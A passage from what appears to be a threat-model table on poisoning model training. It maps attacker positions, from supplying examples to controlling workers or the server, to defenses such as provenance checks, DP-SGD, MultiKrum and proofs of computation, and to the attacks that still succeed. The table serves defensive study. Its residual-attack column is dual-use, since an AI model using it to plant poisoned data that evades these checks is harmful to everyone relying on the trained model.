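| Supplies some examples before training | Provenance checks, limits per source, content and gradient filters, per-sample clipping; DP-SGD against a handful of examples | Many poisoned examples with ordinary-looking content and gradients |
| Sees the parameters and adds new examples to every batch | Fix the dataset before training, keep the parameters private, apply MultiKrum to per-sample gradients | Examples that imitate normal variation |
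| Chooses the order or grouping of genuine examples | Commit to a random seed, log the examples that reach the model | Poisoned content already in the dataset |
| Controls a minority of workers | Clip each report, use worker momentum and robust aggregation, require proof that gradients come from committed data | Small coordinated deviations if there is no proof, and poisoned data even if there is |
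| Controls half or more of the workers | Recompute the reports or require proofs; check the data independently | Poisoned data that pass the checks, since no aggregation rule can guarantee a good result |
| Controls the server or the whole training run | Outside recomputation or proof of every step, including the declared clipping and aggregation | Bad data that the declared rules allow |
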